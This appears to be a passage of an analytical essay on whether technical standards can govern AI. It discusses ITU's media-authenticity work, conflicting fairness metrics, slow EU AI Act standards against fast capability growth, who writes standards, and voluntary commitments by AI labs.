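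ITU-T's Study Group 21 was working on such a standard in 2025. The draft, H.VADS, sets out requirements, metrics and methods for assessing services that check whether videos are authentic. Its usefulness will depend largely on whether it deals with these points.

### The two papers of July 2025

AMAS launched its technical and policy papers on 11 July 2025, according to a press release in EEJournal (2025). Staff of ITU, ISO and IEC prepared them, and neither paper went through the organizations' formal approval processes.

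The technical paper sorts standards into five categories:

- content provenance
- trust and authenticity, meaning methods for checking that content is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it
- asset identifiers, which are unique codes for media files
- rights declarations, which tell others how they may use a work and can include a request not to train AI on it
- watermarking

ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025) credits the paper with "over 35" standards in six categories, but the paper has 34 numbered entries in five. Twenty-two were listed as "published", and the other 12 were in progress or had just started. The selection is also rather loose, and includes a 2012 review article on watermarking medical images and robots.txt, the file website owners use to ask automated crawlers to stay away. The only finished ITU Recommendation on the list is a 2018 framework for trust-based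 media services.

The paper does not list any gaps, although Sala wrote that it reveals where they are. Its conclusion recommends harmonising overlapping standards, developing frameworks that work together, exploring new watermarks for synthetic media, and promoting adoption through education and pilot projects. These aims are reasonable, but they do not identify a work item that a committee could take up next.

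The entries still have some gaps. AMAS's terms of reference include detection, but it has no category of its own, and the only entry devoted to assessing detectors, H.VADS, is an unfinished draft. Only one entry deals solely with audio, although Buttle and Parokkil warn about criminals who clone voices. The signing standards also overlap considerably. C2PA's specification covers any kind of media, including video, while H.MMAUTH and a standard for streaming video have their own ways of authenticating video. Under the terms of reference, the technical strand is meant to analyse how widely industry has adopted each standard, but the entries give only publication status, so a regulator cannot tell from them which standards companies use.

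Buttle and Parokkil organise the policy paper's advice to regulators around prevention, detection and response. Prevention includes labels, watermarks, provenance records and public education, while response includes penalties, ways to dispute a decision, and blocking websites that repeatedly host infringing content. They advise governments to refer to international standards in their rules, giving priority to those developed through transparent processes with many kinds of participants, and to decide how conformity assessment will check compliance. The recommended standards include those of the organisations that published the paper, and Parokkil works for ISO.

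The checklists are probably the most practical part. A regulator can use them to work out which kinds of content a rule covers, which ministries need to take part, whether the measures are voluntary or mandatory, what the penalties are, and whether anyone has the capacity to enforce them. A country that doesn't know whether it can enforce its rules has little reason to spend time choosing between watermarking standards.

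The paper also includes a matrix of standards, guidance and regulations, on the principle that an organisation gets more assurance by combining more of them. That is doubtful, because adding a standard for managing AI risks to one for signing pictures may improve how a company is run, but it gives a reader no further evidence about a particular picture. On certification, Buttle and Parokkil ask, without answering, whether regulators should develop something like the EU's conformity assessments for high-risk AI to cover generative AI and media authentication.

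### AMAS in 2026 and the use of its work

According to Sala in *Building trust in AI-generated media*, AMAS released a policy paper in July 2026 on the laws that different regions are developing for generative AI, along with an updated version of the technical paper. Sala described a shift from identifying the problem to tracking standards and policies as they change. Sala also called for laws on AI and deepfakes to include media literacy, so that people learn to question and verify what they see.

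AMAS also ran a one-year programme for young researchers, who presented three projects at that month's AI for Good summit (Sala, in *From deepfakes to digital trust*). One, STOP&SCAN, teaches people to pause and check a message's source and content before acting on it. Another, Policy-as-Code, is an interactive map of different countries' rules for AI-generated content. Its makers want to add a "compliance passport", a machine-readable record based on C2PA that would travel with a file across borders.

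The third project, AMITO, is a tool on Telegram and WhatsApp that checks suspicious pictures and videos forwarded by users. It examines provenance data, signs of manipulation and public sources, then gives a verdict and explains the evidence and the uncertainty. People will mostly forward things they already doubt, so the share of synthetic items should be higher than in the news site example, which should make a flag more reliable. Sala gives no error rates, so we can't estimate how much more reliable.

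There is little sign so far that others have used AMAS's work. Neither of Sala's July 2026 articles names a law, standard or platform that has drawn on it, though Sala chairs the group and would have had every reason to mention one. The Japanese Standards Association did translate both 2025 papers, so at least one national standards body thought them worth circulating. Staff from TikTok and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs spoke at AMAS's 2025 workshop, according to ITU's programme, but that does not commit either company to anything. AMITO is on WhatsApp and Telegram, but this does not show that either company has adopted AMAS's recommendations.

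C2PA's own standard has attracted more interest from industry. In November 2026, for example, two Reuters employees discussed its role in news production with Priestley (2026) in *Why open standards 'can get everyone on the same journey'*. AMAS deserves little credit for this interest, since C2PA and its specification existed before the 2024 workshop.

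## Whether technical standards can turn principles into practice

The case for using standards to govern AI is older than AI Governance Day. In *Standards for AI Governance*, a 2019 report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Peter Cihon argued that countries competing for AI companies might relax their rules, and that existing standards bodies could help prevent this. These bodies already knew how to get experts to agree, and governments and customers had ways to enforce the results. Cihon thought the joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC was the most promising place to take part, and set ITU aside because its scope had historically been narrower. He called standards "a first step" in *AI & Global Governance*, a shorter version from July 2019.

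The argument has five premises:

1. Someone can restate a principle as a requirement that an outsider can check.
2. The standards bodies can agree on the requirement before it goes out of date.
3. The people affected have a say in it.
4. Developers adopt it.
5. Meeting the requirement achieves the principle's aim.

### Restating a principle as a checkable requirement

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation has to adopt an AI policy, decide who is responsible for what, assess the risks and the effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can check all of this from documents and interviews. But the standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum level of fairness.

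Other standards could set a measurable limit, such as requiring that a face recognition system wrongly match no more than one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. To check compliance, an auditor needs suitable test data and an agreed measure, but several measures of fairness conflict with each other.

Suppose a hiring tool screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, and in both groups it selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

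| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 5 | 8 |
| Total selected out of 100 | 45 | 24 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The tool is fair by one measure, since its error rates are the same for both groups, but unfair by another, since an applicant from group B is about half as likely to be selected. It would fail the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US agencies adopted in 1978, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. Better engineering can't remove this conflict, because as long as the groups have different shares of qualified applicants, equal selection rates require unequal error rates, unless the tool is no better than chance. Someone has to decide which measure matters more, and a committee of engineers has no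 special authority to do so.

However, the committee can define each measure precisely, require developers to report all of them on specified data, and let a legislature choose the measure and the threshold. Regulators in different countries could then at least compare the same numbers.

Human rights are harder to restate. Whether surveillance violates the right to privacy depends on whether it is necessary and proportionate, which can't be measured as a quantity. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, called the Seoul Statement "an important first step". But its *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) also describes how some standards cover only a few rights or replace them with words like "ethics" and "trust". Others defer to "applicable legal requirements", so the same surveillance product could comply in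 two countries even though people in one have far weaker protection. The coalition wants technical specifications to incorporate international human rights norms directly.

At the Seoul summit the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, presented its AI treaty and HUDERIA as a "crucial bridge" to technical standards. HUDERIA is its method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights. A management standard could require such an assessment, and an auditor could check that the company consulted the people affected and acted on what it found. A measurable standard could supply some of the evidence, such as error rates for different groups. Neither kind of standard can settle whether the remaining interference with someone's rights is justified, which is a question for courts.

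### Drafting times and the pace of AI

The European Union's standards for the AI Act show how long this work can take. The European Commission formally requested them in May 2023, according to its Joint Research Centre. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the request. They approved the first standard, EN 18286, in June 2026 and published it in July, 38 months after the request. The explanations given for the delay in Adam Leon Smith's newsletter include the complexity of the task, limited resources, a very large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that no existing international work covered.

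AI has been advancing much faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would double ten times during a three-year drafting project, growing about 1,000-fold. Public models can now reach about 27 hours, so the same trend would take them to about 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work.

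The trend may well not last three years, but measurement errors would not change the projection much. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the 3.6-month estimate is off by 10% in either direction, the time horizon would still grow by a factor of between about 550 and 2,200 over three years.

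If a committee started work today on a test for deciding which AI agents need extra safeguards, nearly all new agents would therefore probably pass, or nearly all would fail, by the time the test was published, and it would no longer help decide which ones need the safeguards.

Many standards don't depend on the model capabilities that METR estimates, so they need not go out of date as quickly. The standard dimensions of a shipping container, one of Cihon's examples, did not need to change when ships became larger. A format for signing a picture can outlast many generations of image generators, and a rule that a company must test its system and keep records before release makes sense however capable the system is.

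This is a good reply for processes and interfaces, but the standards that last longest contain the least detail about how an AI system should behave, which is what most principles are about. A possible compromise is to put the duty to test in a standard that changes slowly and the tests themselves in a separate document that specialists update every few months. The specialists would then be making many of the important decisions, so someone would have to supervise them.

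Standards bodies can also shorten their procedures. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to publish delayed AI standards without a final formal vote if the public enquiry had a positive result. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), committees would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. The two bodies called the measure exceptional and temporary. Skipping the vote saves time, but a standard may be published with a serious problem that was found during the enquiry.

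### Who writes the standards

Companies have traditionally led standards work, and for many subjects this was reasonable. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, cites the contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD, where governments had little reason to intervene. A standard for hiring systems is different because it affects job applicants, who are unlikely to help write it.

Taking part is expensive. The standards bodies generally don't pay the experts who draft the text, so an employer must cover their salaries and travel, often for years. That is much easier for a large technology company than for a charity or a ministry in a poor country. Attendance is uneven even at ITU, where every member state has a seat. At Study Group 11's July 2026 meeting, 42 countries had delegates, just over a fifth of ITU's member states.

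Outsiders also find it hard to follow the work. The developer of a website that tracks the European AI standards wrote on the AI Standards Hub that getting a clear picture had required access to committee meetings or piecing together fragments from minutes. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has looked into a complaint about how transparent the process is and the mix of experts on the committee.

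In its request, the Commission demanded measures to help small companies and civil society take part. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, contributed to EN 18286 from the start. So affected groups can have a say, though one consumer organisation cannot speak for everyone an AI system might harm. The Global Network Initiative wants standards bodies to support such participants as well as admit them. But broader participation slows consensus, and the drafting is already too slow.

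Some countries have far more influence than others. In November 2026, China's market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). Of these, 29 are foundational, on subjects such as data governance, security and trustworthiness, and 49 are for particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. The regulator also said that China and several other countries had jointly developed a guideline on the risks of generative AI.

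The report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, does not list the 78 standards or explain what leading one involves. The number is still large, since all 78 would make up about a tenth of the entries in the standards bodies' shared database if they were included there.

Whoever writes the first draft of a standard has an advantage but cannot dictate the result, because other members still have to agree and the rules of these bodies favour technical arguments. But as Cihon points out, experts can often defend several versions of a standard on technical grounds, and different versions benefit different companies and countries.

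Cihon reported in 2019 that both the United States and China treated international AI standards as a priority. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes how the two countries have since grown further apart on AI. The American attempt to keep ITU out of AI governance could backfire in standard-setting, because if American experts take less part in a committee, its work may continue with Chinese experts writing more of it.

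### How voluntary standards gain force

Cihon's report distinguishes two kinds of standards by the incentives to follow them. With a Wi-Fi protocol, every company benefits from using what the others use, so nobody needs to enforce it. With a pollution standard, a company pays to comply while other people benefit, so each company is better off ignoring it unless someone makes compliance worthwhile. Most standards for fairness or safety are closer to pollution standards.

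Buyers can make it worthwhile for companies to follow standards. When EU governments buy goods and services, they must draw on European or international standards where these exist, and the US Department of Defense writes some standards into its software contracts. Large companies make similar demands of their suppliers. Such requirements can spread a standard widely. For example, the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 had nearly 40,000 certificates in 159 countries in 2017. Following standards can also lower insurance premiums and protect a company in lawsuits.

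Trade law gives standards another kind of force. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country that regulates a product has to use the relevant international standard where one exists and is effective and appropriate. For example, a government that wants its own test for AI in medical devices may have to explain why an existing ISO test will not do. This makes national rules more alike, but it is weaker than it sounds:

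- The agreement does not oblige any country to regulate.
- Countries can depart from a standard over urgent problems of safety or national security.
- Legal scholars disagree about whether it covers purely digital products.
- It does not cover basic AI research.
- Governments rarely litigate. Cihon cites WTO figures from 2015 of some 25,000 notices of national measures and six disputes.

The EU's AI Act offers a stronger incentive. If a company follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has requested and approved for this purpose, regulators presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that it meets those requirements. The Commission first checks the standard against the law and then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according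 to its *General FAQ*. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists 14 October 2026 as the date the reference to EN 18286 took effect.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring the same benefit. EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers of high-risk AI, such as hiring software. BSI (2026), the British national standards body, explained in a webinar that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO's general quality standard matches those duties as written; neither, for instance, covers a strategy for complying with the regulation. European committees can save work by adopting ISO and IEC texts where they fit, but here they had to write their own.

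Tying a law to standards also means that late standards can delay the law. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the first date to 2 December 2027, for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and the second to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its preamble lists the delayed standards among the causes of a heavier compliance burden than expected. High-risk systems already on the market by these dates are mostly exempt until their designs change significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The delay therefore lets more systems qualify for this exemption.

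The EU allowed a shorter delay for the AI Act's rule on marking synthetic media. Companies whose generators were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The rule gives them a legal reason to use provenance records or watermarks.

### The developers of the most capable models

Cihon noted in 2019 that leading AI research organisations were "conspicuously absent" from standards work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found broad agreement that standards are important for the safety of the most advanced AI, but it was often unclear what type of standard people meant.

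In the United States, these developers are now making safety commitments by another route. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards, meaning each company's own rules, for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes part of the deal as "police yourselves". The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

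The deadline for internal standards came four months after the accord, while the first European standard took more than three years. The companies could move quickly because each can set its own standards without the others' agreement, but outsiders may be unable to compare the results. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the criticism is correct.

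International standards could help fill this gap. ISO and IEC already publish requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and the accord's signatories could choose auditors who meet them. At least one signatory, Anthropic, announced in January 2025 that it had been certified against the standard. But the standard covers how a company is run, and an auditor who can check a company's procedures may not be able to tell whether its newest model is dangerous.

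### Whether meeting a standard achieves the aim

ISO 14001, a standard for how organisations manage their effects on the environment, is a useful precedent for ISO/IEC 42001. By 2017 there were over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. Cihon, who supports standards, credits ISO 14001 with spreading better practices among middling companies but concedes that it "has not solved larger environmental challenges". That is a rather harsh test for a voluntary standard, and a fairer one is whether certified facilities pollute less than they otherwise would have. The number of certificates doesn't show this, nor will the number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates show whether AI has become fairer.

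A company can follow every procedure that a management standard requires, fail to notice that its hiring tool rejects qualified older applicants, and keep its certificate. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the new standard "changes everything", which seems overstated for a quality management standard.

Measurable standards have other problems. Developers may tune a system so that it performs well on the test data but worse on real applicants. The measure may also cover only part of the aim, as with provenance records that social networks remove.

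Each type of standard can partly make up for the other's weakness. A measured result can show that a well-documented process isn't working. A management system requires the company to keep checking after the official test and to keep records that an investigator can use when something goes wrong. Using both is worthwhile because it makes harm less likely and easier to trace, even if it can't guarantee that a system is fair.

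Under the AI Act, if a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the authorities must order the company to deal with the risk, even if the system meets all the Act's requirements. Many countries have no regulator with such powers over AI, so a certificate may be the only protection people there get.
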